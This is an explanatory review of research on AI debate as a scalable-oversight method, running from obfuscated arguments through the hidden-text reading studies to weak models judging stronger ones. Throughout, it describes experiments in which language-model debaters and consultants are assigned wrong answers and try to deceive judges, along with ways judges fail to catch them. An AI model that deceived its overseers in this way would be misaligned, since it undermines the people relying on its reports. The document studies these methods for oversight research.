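In an April 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes explained why she and Christiano, who had discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments, had moved on to other things. They had looked at enough of these arguments to be "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation", though no one had tested the problem properly. Barnes called the evidence "really not very solid" and wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She also wasn't sure that the team had got all of its proofs about the complexity class MA right.

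Barnes and Christiano had less reason than Irving to keep working on debate. Barnes said that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and that Irving was more inclined to think developers would use something that looked like it. She and Christiano expected developers to use something closer to amplification, and they studied debate because it had much the same weaknesses and was easier to try out with people. Testing amplification on a problem with 30 subquestions takes 30 people, none of whom knows the whole problem, while a debate takes only two debaters and a judge. Once the debates had revealed a problem that no change of rules could fix, they would have learned less from running more.

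### What a model knows but cannot argue for

Barnes and Christiano turned to what models learn from data when there is no step-by-step argument for a debate to examine. In their December 2020 post, they wrote that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better for studying this than more experiments with people.

Their main idea was imitative generalisation, which relies on instructions written by the model, but Barnes described a serious problem with it to Filan. The best-scoring instructions might simply be to copy the answers of a certain neural network. These would fit all the training data, but people would learn nothing about whether to trust the network on new questions. Writing out everything the network has learned isn't practical either. Barnes gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and said that what it has learned would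 be hopelessly inefficient to express as text.

One possible solution was to label the parts of a network and train the labels and the network together. If a part labeled "pointed ears" actually detected boats, people who relied on the label would misidentify dogs, and training would correct the mismatch. This brought the work close to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

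Christiano also wrote about how to get a model to report what it knows, a problem he called eliciting latent knowledge. Irving told Filan that this research is about whether people can get a model to explain itself honestly at all. In his own work, Irving assumed that they roughly could, and studied how people could check an explanation too large to read. For example, an honest model might reach a conclusion from 100 terabytes of data, and someone would still have to decide which small part of its reasoning to show a person. Irving expected to need solutions to both problems, so he didn't see the newer research as a replacement for debate.

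The limits of language models probably slowed the work too. Irving said in 2022 that he still hadn't implemented the full system and that long debates with several rounds would take a while longer. He didn't say that the models were too bad at arguing, but the two studies that year still used arguments written by paid people, partly to collect examples from which models could learn to argue.

### Ngo's defence

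The 2020 result discouraged some people, but Richard Ngo published *Why I'm excited about Debate* a few weeks later, in January 2021. He had once thought debate impractical, but now considered it probably the most exciting existing direction in AI safety.

Ngo thought obfuscated arguments were less worrying than they looked, partly because the OpenAI team had chosen physics puzzles that sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. No leading physicist had examined the arguments, and people might learn to refute them after a few weeks' practice with such puzzles. The debaters also couldn't make and test predictions. He pointed out that people had debated for thousands of years and gained little knowledge outside mathematics, then made rapid progress once they also relied on empirical predictions.

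Allowing predictions would help with many disputes about physics. It would help less in judging whether an AI system's plan will end in disaster, because people need the answer before they carry out the plan.

Ngo also thought Barnes and Christiano expected too much in wanting debate to bring out everything a model knows, since even a cooperative human expert can't put all their knowledge into words. Bringing out part of a model's knowledge would still be useful, and to prevent catastrophes, debate only has to be reliable enough to detect them. This reply is reasonable if dangerous plans are easier to expose than subtle errors, which Ngo expected but didn't show.

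Ngo's case for debate was mostly about how people would use advanced AI. He argued that systems that only answer questions could supply the main ideas behind scientific advances and help with safety research. Before trusting a system with an important task, people would naturally question it about its plans and ask other systems to check the answers, so debating would be a useful skill even if developers mainly relied on another safety method. Ngo was less sure that debate could remove unsafe goals a model had acquired earlier in training, which he compared to removing people's survival instinct.

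In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that people's ability to recognise good arguments fails if something searches hard enough for ways to exploit it. He compared this to an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they used the word "omelet", which worked until spammers filled their pages with the word.

He also gave an example in which the rating people give an answer is the sum of its true value and an independent error. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, but the value has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 10. An answer rated 11 then has a true value of 1 on average, and the other 10 points are error, so searching for higher ratings mostly finds larger errors.

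Ngo agreed that people's judgement would eventually fail. He hoped that debate would let them judge more complicated arguments before that happened, and that this would be enough to find a better method. He had no strong view on whether this hope was justified.

### Irving's broader version of debate

By 2022, Irving saw debate as one of many ways for models to criticise their own answers. He told AXRP he was fairly confident that future models would do this, but less sure about the rest of the design. He called obfuscated arguments an unsolved obstacle and said that most of the major uncertainties about debate remained.

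In the 2018 proposal, the judge only listened and then chose a winner. Irving had come to think that judges should also ask questions and say what they currently believed. Debaters would have a reason to encourage this, because a debater who thought she was winning could ask for the judge's opinion and correct any misunderstanding before the verdict.

Filan worried that debaters who learned a lot about a judge could manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe if a malicious debater were harmless only because it understood people poorly. He wanted rules under which honest play wins even against a debater that knows the judge well.

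Irving also described recent DeepMind projects as steps towards debate. In one, a language model wrote about a million questions meant to make another model misbehave, and a classifier picked out the replies that people might need to check. Another, GopherCite, taught a model to support its answers with quotations. Irving wanted quotations because every debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and there are too few facts that everyone already knows. He had learned from earlier work that even summaries often need outside information, such as the meaning of a technical term or the value of a foreign currency.

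### Two tests on hard reading questions

The first published test of this period, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used questions about stories instead of physics. The passages came from the QuALITY collection and were about 5,000 words long, mostly science fiction. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

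Fourteen freelance writers read the passages and argued for the answers they were given. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotes from the passage. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the passage and saw either nothing else, the quotes from both sides, or the quotes and both arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Parrish and colleagues don't give the total number of judgements, but it would be about 13,000 for the 1,472 pairs of arguments they released.

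Parrish and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when they were given quotes, but that adding arguments to the quotes didn't help. The researchers divided the questions into three groups by how they had chosen each question's wrong answer. Depending on the group, judges were right 63 to 70% of the time with the passage alone, 72 to 74% with quotes, and 68 to 72% with quotes and arguments. In every group, accuracy was lower with the arguments than with the quotes alone.

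Some judges distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who completed a survey, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped relying on them later, though this made no clear difference to their accuracy. Giving judges more time didn't seem to help either, since a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced similar results. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer could respond to the other.

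Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, judges had the passage and quotes but no arguments.

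Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure of the answer. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were overconfident.

| What judges saw besides the passage | Abstain if less sure than | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotes, arguments and counter-arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
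| Quotes | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotes, arguments and counter-arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges were 81% accurate without arguments and 78% accurate with them under the first payment scheme, and 83% accurate either way under the second. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The paper doesn't report how many judgements the 16 judges made, so it is hard to know how small an effect the study could have detected.

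Poorly written arguments probably don't explain the result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and every type averaged more than 7 out of 10. Most counter-arguments responded to the argument they attacked. But some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, and both answers could be partly right, so debate may not help much with them.

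### Why later studies found a benefit

From 2023, several studies found that debate did help judges. Adding more turns probably wasn't the reason. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

A more likely reason for the negative results in 2022 is that judges could search the passage themselves. In the later studies with positive results, judges usually couldn't read the text, so they depended on the debaters for evidence. The studies also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had quotes and arguments with judges who had only the same kind of quotes, so they measured only what the arguments added. Later researchers often compared debate with consultancy, which is easier to beat because the judge may hear only a case for the wrong answer.

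The debaters also changed from freelance writers to language models, which researchers could train to win. In the self-play study, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, even in one-turn debates where neither debater could answer the other. The 2022 results are therefore good evidence that written arguments add little for hurried readers who already have the text and the best quotes from both sides. They are much weaker evidence about judges who can't check the text.

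### Critiques and non-expert supervisors

Other research in 2022 tested simpler kinds of help from language models. William Saunders and Ouyang, who had both worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, co-wrote *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. This tested the first step of a debate, in which a model points out a problem, but there was no opponent to reply.

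The same year, Samuel Bowman and colleagues proposed a way to measure scalable oversight in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts try to answer questions correctly with the help of a model that knows more than they do but is unreliable, and researchers then check their answers against those of experts. In a first trial, people who could chat with such a model did better than the model alone or people without it. Researchers could now measure whether a method helped supervisors without waiting for AI systems that surpassed every expert.

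Bowman was also the last author of both studies by Parrish and colleagues, but he still favored debate after their results. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described debates between AI systems with a human moderator as his group's main approach. He wanted every answer that people rely on to be based on something a person has fully understood.

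## Does debate help a judge who has not read the text?

After the negative results of 2022, researchers stopped showing the judge the story. The debaters read all of it, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Debaters can quote the story, and software marks each quotation that matches the text. The judge can trust that a marked quotation is real, but doesn't know what the debaters have left out.

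### Why researchers hid the text

Language models in 2023 were not yet clearly more able than people, so researchers used a gap in information instead of a gap in capability, as in the 2018 experiment with digits. Anyone who has read a story is an expert on it compared with someone who hasn't. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael of New York University calls this set-up a proxy for "sandwiching", a kind of test with non-experts that Bowman and colleagues tried in 2022. Good sandwiching tests are hard to build and repeat, while a collection of stories provides hundreds of questions with known answers.

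Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had first tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they report that when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine of ten sets of test questions than a model answering without a debate. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to argue well. Debates between GPT-4 debaters didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2. Debaters assigned a wrong answer also tended to admit it was wrong, probably because their developers had trained them to be honest.

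A story avoids most of these problems. It is long enough to contain passages that seem to support a wrong answer, so a debater can defend that answer without conceding. The judge can't ignore the debate and rely on general knowledge. Researchers can also use their best model as the judge, which mattered because weaker models judged badly. Dan Valentine, a co-author, said in the online discussion of the paper that the team had spent only a few weeks on the earlier attempts, and that their failure was therefore not strong evidence against debate.

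### Student debaters and human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters because they wanted the strongest debaters available. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team. Everyone both debated and judged, but no one judged two questions about the same story.

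The questions came from QuALITY, the collection that Parrish and colleagues had used. Michael and colleagues kept the questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader got right without a time limit. The stories were old science fiction, so judges could rarely guess the answer. In 91% of debates, the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

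Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each statement could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which was about 28,000 characters long. After each round, the judge could ask questions. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and either ended or continued the debate.

In consultancy, the judge could also ask questions, and the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as one debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text in both conditions.

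Each judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they continued the session. A judge who said 50% immediately would score −1. The second term gave judges a reason to stop when they expected to learn little from another round. Without it, they could have continued until the debaters had revealed the whole story.

| Debaters or consultant | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
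|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. Human debates were about a third shorter than human consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8%. Judges of human debates scored −0.89 on average, compared with −1.24 for human consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and ending the session.

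The ten-point difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

Consultancy did worse than debate because dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because catching it in a lie was enough for judges to reject its answer, whereas an honest consultant could never remove all doubt. GPT-4 also debated poorly. It often failed to answer its opponent, and 35% of the text it quoted had already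 appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

Michael and colleagues suggest that as experts become more skilled, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less so. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% versus 78%), and less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% versus 80%). This pattern is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't establish it, because they found no significant difference between the GPT-4 sessions and either the human debates or the human consultancies.

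### How the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could supply it.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument. In a third, the judge stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had persuaded them. These percentages are rough because there were only about two dozen failed debates. Michael and colleagues expected that better debaters and more training for judges would prevent many of these mistakes, but the dishonest debaters would also be more skilled.

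In his slides for *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), co-author Samuel Bowman called 84% good but not perfect. He noted that it had taken many months of intensive work, so there might not be much more to gain on these stories. But two of the best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

It is also hard to tell whether honest debaters won because the truth was easier to defend or because the dishonest debaters weren't good enough. Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed a better dishonest strategy. They think finding out might require AI debaters, which researchers could push much harder to win.

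### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues ran the same kind of test with language models in both debating roles. Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each. A consultant could use 300 words. The software labelled a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

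The main tests used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, for the debaters. The human judges were 21 paid annotators, chosen from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | Debate | Judge who has read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (from an earlier study) |

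In direct judging, the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so even a perfect reasoner would have had to guess. Direct judging is a low bar here because almost any reliable information about the story would help. The comparison with consultancy is more informative, and debate had a clear advantage there with both kinds of judge.

Human judges also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. In debates where the judge didn't take part, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, and accuracy on the remaining 65% of questions rose to 94%. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

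### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them, by selecting or revising their arguments. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer. In the first, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story, chose the one most likely to convince the judge. In one example, that model gave the better of two arguments a 99.98% chance of winning and the other about 95%. In the second method, a model criticised the argument and the debater revised it.

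They used these methods with four language models to produce 20 debaters of different strengths, then ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that a debater couldn't do well just by getting the easier side. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

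Khan and colleagues also rated debaters separately on arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a high rating. Human judges also did worse when the debaters were weaker models.

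Selecting the most persuasive arguments had the opposite effect for consultants. It helped them more when they were defending the wrong answer, so the judge became less accurate. Training that rewards persuasion would therefore probably make judges less accurate under consultancy and more accurate under debate, at least on these stories.

This is the most encouraging result for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it has another possible explanation. All the debaters were based on models already trained with human feedback, which tends to make them better at defending true answers than false ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that debate may not work as well with deceptive models. When a reader suggested using a model without such training, a co-author replied that they had tried one, but it could hardly follow the debate instructions.

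The reader who brought up the hidden text in the online discussion thought the paper's abstract overstated the result by saying that debate "consistently helps" without mentioning how narrow the test was. Valentine agreed to qualify the claim. The abstract in the conference version doesn't name the reading task, but the abstract in a later version does.

### A small replication

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the experiment with the original code for about $60. He used GPT-4-Turbo in every role, asked 40 questions and took each debater's first argument instead of selecting the most persuasive one. The judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% after reading the story. Accuracy was 97.5% with a consultant arguing for the right answer and 32.5% with one arguing for the wrong answer. These two figures average 65%, although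 Fleming's table gives 57.5%.

The figure for debate is based on only 40 questions, so it could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The replication shows that someone else could get a similar result without selecting for persuasiveness. Since it used the same code, model and collection of stories, it provides no evidence about other kinds of questions.

### What the verified quotations contribute

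A judge who can't read the story can still trust that verified quotations are real. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the debaters' arguments, only their quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters could lie more easily about the story. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments made it less accurate because they helped the dishonest side more.

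Parrish and colleagues had found much the same pattern in people who could search the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, 81% of the 16 human judges who completed a survey also said they relied mostly on quotations. So the benefit may come largely from having two opponents choose evidence from the text, and much less from their reasoning about it. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because they make debates easier for people to read and closer to how people would use language models.

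They accept that their results apply only when debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates on other subjects to have their own sources of evidence, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics.

That may work for many factual disputes. It is less clear what would replace a quotation when both sides agree on the facts but dispute whether a long chain of reasoning is sound. The judge might be able to check a single step, as in the 2018 proposal, but would have to understand it, whereas checking that a sentence appears in a story takes no understanding. Khan and colleagues also note that a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any source.

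### How weak a rival consultancy is

Consultancy is meant to represent ordinary training on human feedback. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case because the consultant tries to deceive the judge half the time. They chose an even split so that the judge would start with the same odds as in a debate, and they acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time.

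This choice affects the comparison. Suppose Fleming's consultant had argued for the right answer on 90% of questions and the judge had reacted in the same way. The judge would have been right 91% of the time (0.9 × 97.5% + 0.1 × 32.5%), compared with 82.5% for debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant argued for the right answer about 77% of the time. For a model that is usually right, debate could therefore make the judge less accurate than a consultant would.

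Oversight depends on which mistakes a judge makes, as well as on overall accuracy. When the consultant was wrong, the judge noticed only a third of the time. If the few wrong answers are the dangerous ones, a method that catches more of them may be worth some extra mistakes on other questions. Having the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time is a reasonable way to test this, but a poor way to estimate how much debate would improve on ordinary practice.

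Some of the gap also came from the judge. In his talk, Michael said that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues was far too easy to persuade, and agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always agreed would be right half the time, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a different consultant 72% of the time. The judge's tendency to agree can't explain the whole result, since debate also beat consultancy by ten points with human judges, but it makes the model judge's 54% accuracy under consultancy a weak baseline.

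The self-play study, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, included a stronger baseline called double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments and the judge reads both. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and fairly little from the debaters responding to each other. Khan and colleagues had found something similar when they varied the length of their debates. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater has seen the other's argument.

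The 2018 proposal relies on rebuttal to narrow a large dispute to a small claim. Debaters in the story experiments hardly needed to do this, because they could often go straight to the relevant passage.

### Why obfuscated arguments hardly arise

Michael and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments, which had stopped the OpenAI team, were not a significant problem in their own debates. They point out that the OpenAI team had chosen tricky questions to look for the limits of debate, and had not given judges quotations or let them question the debaters.

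The task probably explains much of the difference. The honest debater has a text short enough to read several times, and one sentence from it may refute a false claim. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had used quotations poorly in 67% of them. Often the debater had left out a passage from the story that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. A better debater would have found the passage, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither debater can find the flaw.

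In 26% of the failed debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. These cases are closer to the ones that worried the OpenAI team, though a question about a character's motives doesn't require an argument with a thousand steps.

Michael and colleagues hoped that judges could report low confidence when a debate confused them, and so avoid being sure of a wrong answer. Their own judges weren't yet reliable enough for this. When the judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues recommended watching for obfuscated arguments in debates on harder questions, where a short quotation might not settle the dispute.

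All these results come from models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, and researchers hid the text partly to work around the older models' limits. Valentine wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates with nothing hidden once a clearly stronger model was available. Kenton and colleagues included tests of this general kind in 2024, and later work moved towards judges who see everything the debaters see.

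## Does debate help a judge who is less able?

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, but people who supervise advanced AI may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Researchers can imitate this gap in ability by showing the judge and the debaters the same question and using a weaker model as the judge. The debaters then can't help just by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen, so they have to make a hard question easier to judge, which was the aim of the 2018 proposal.

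### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and direct judging on nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates lasted three rounds. On every question, the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

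Three of the tasks still hid a text from the judge. Five hid nothing: school and college subjects, questions that invite common misconceptions, mathematical word problems, logic puzzles and very hard science questions. The ninth used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

| Kind of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B (no better) |
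| Nothing hidden | Better | Gemma 7B: worse. GPT-3.5: better (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro: no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro: worse |
| Images, nothing hidden (Gemini 1.5 Pro judging) | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges when nothing is hidden from them, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence, because if debate made no difference, at least one of four independent comparisons would give a p-value this low about 14% of the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called these results a little disappointing and said models weren't yet very good at judging or debating.

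Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't make use of it. An honest debater can therefore find the flaw and still lose if the judge doesn't recognise it as one. In six of the other twelve debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

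Changes to the debates made little difference. One round worked as well as three, and letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts didn't make the judge more accurate. Stronger debaters helped the judge slightly, but less than in the earlier experiments with hidden stories. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions directly much more than to judge debates. If so, training them to judge might help.

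### Letting the model choose its answer

A consultant with an assigned answer is a weak baseline for debate, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer it would have given on its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

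Under these conditions, debate no longer made the judge more accurate overall. On the hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate with a consultant than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with debate or a consultant, and the weaker judges did better with a consultant.

However, the judge tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge somewhat less accurate when the consultant had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. The gain in accuracy probably matters more for supervision than the loss.

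### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, uses a similar comparison with models from 2025 and 2026. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. In consultancy, it then defends the solution to the judge. In debate, another copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. The judge then decides whether the solution is right.

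Nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong, and both debaters can win. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer but the debate less like the zero-sum game proposed in 2018. One reader objected online that it looked more like an elaborate grading system, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The experiment therefore tests whether an independent critic helps a weaker judge, not whether an honest debater beats a dishonest one.

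The problems were 976 programming challenges and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the table, "solves alone" is the share of problems each model solved by itself. The last three columns give the judge's macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solves alone (debater, judge) | Judge sees solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
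|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

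Debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant 14 to 16 points on three pairings. The difference was not significant on the other two (p = 0.23 for gpt-oss and 0.93 for the smaller Qwen models). The size of the gain depended partly on the judging prompt. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14 points to about 7.

Giving the judge a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so more text alone didn't explain the benefit of debate. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw no further speeches did as well as those who read the full debate, and the two groups reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time on the three successful pairings.

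### When the critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, so this alone doesn't explain the split.

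The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judges had done their own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done so in 91–100% of cases with a critic. The other two judges checked less when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and it tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

But the successful judges may also have relied heavily on the critic. Their scores were within three points of the critic's own. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because the critic makes mistakes on harder problems, but the researchers acknowledge that much of the benefit probably comes from judges copying a more capable critic. Copying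 works only while the critic is honest, and these results don't show that the judge could resist a deceptive one.

In every pairing, the judge and debaters also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. A critic from another developer might notice different ones, but a judge might find its arguments harder to follow.

The researchers also describe their results as a threshold of judge ability, below which debate doesn't help. On the programming problems, only the most able of the three judges benefited. But three judges are too few to establish where a threshold lies, and it seems to vary by subject. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, which the researchers added in June 2026, debate did improve gpt-oss-20B's accuracy over consultancy by 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.1).

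Other experiments also suggest that a judge can be too weak. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models each judged a tournament between the same four debaters. Six produced the same ranking. The weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could hardly tell the debaters apart, apparently because it had trouble with long texts and instructions. But the tournament tested whether judges agreed about which debater argued best, so it doesn't show that the six were right about the answers.

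### Why accuracy can mislead

A judge can score well on raw accuracy by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Opus 4.6 solves 60.5% of the puzzles, so a judge who approved every solution would be right 60.5% of the time without catching a single mistake. Training on that judge's verdicts would reward wrong solutions as much as right ones. Consultancy pushes judges towards approval because they hear only a defence of the solution. On the three successful pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same.

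Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions by averaging the F1 scores for each. The F1 score for wrong solutions is the harmonic mean of the proportion of solutions the judge called wrong that were wrong and the proportion of wrong solutions the judge caught. It is low if either proportion is low. The judge who approves everything has an F1 of 0.75 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

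The reader who questioned whether this was debate pointed out that macro-F1 is biased too, because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided. When half the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores about 0.40 if it says "right" 90% of the time and 0.50 if it says "right" half the time. A protocol could therefore appear to improve judges when it only made them say "right" less often.

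The researchers responded by calculating balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. A judge whose verdicts don't depend on the solution scores 50%, however often it calls solutions right.

| Pairing | Gain in accuracy from debate, in points (95% interval) | Gain in balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | 14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
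| Opus, puzzles | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | 13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
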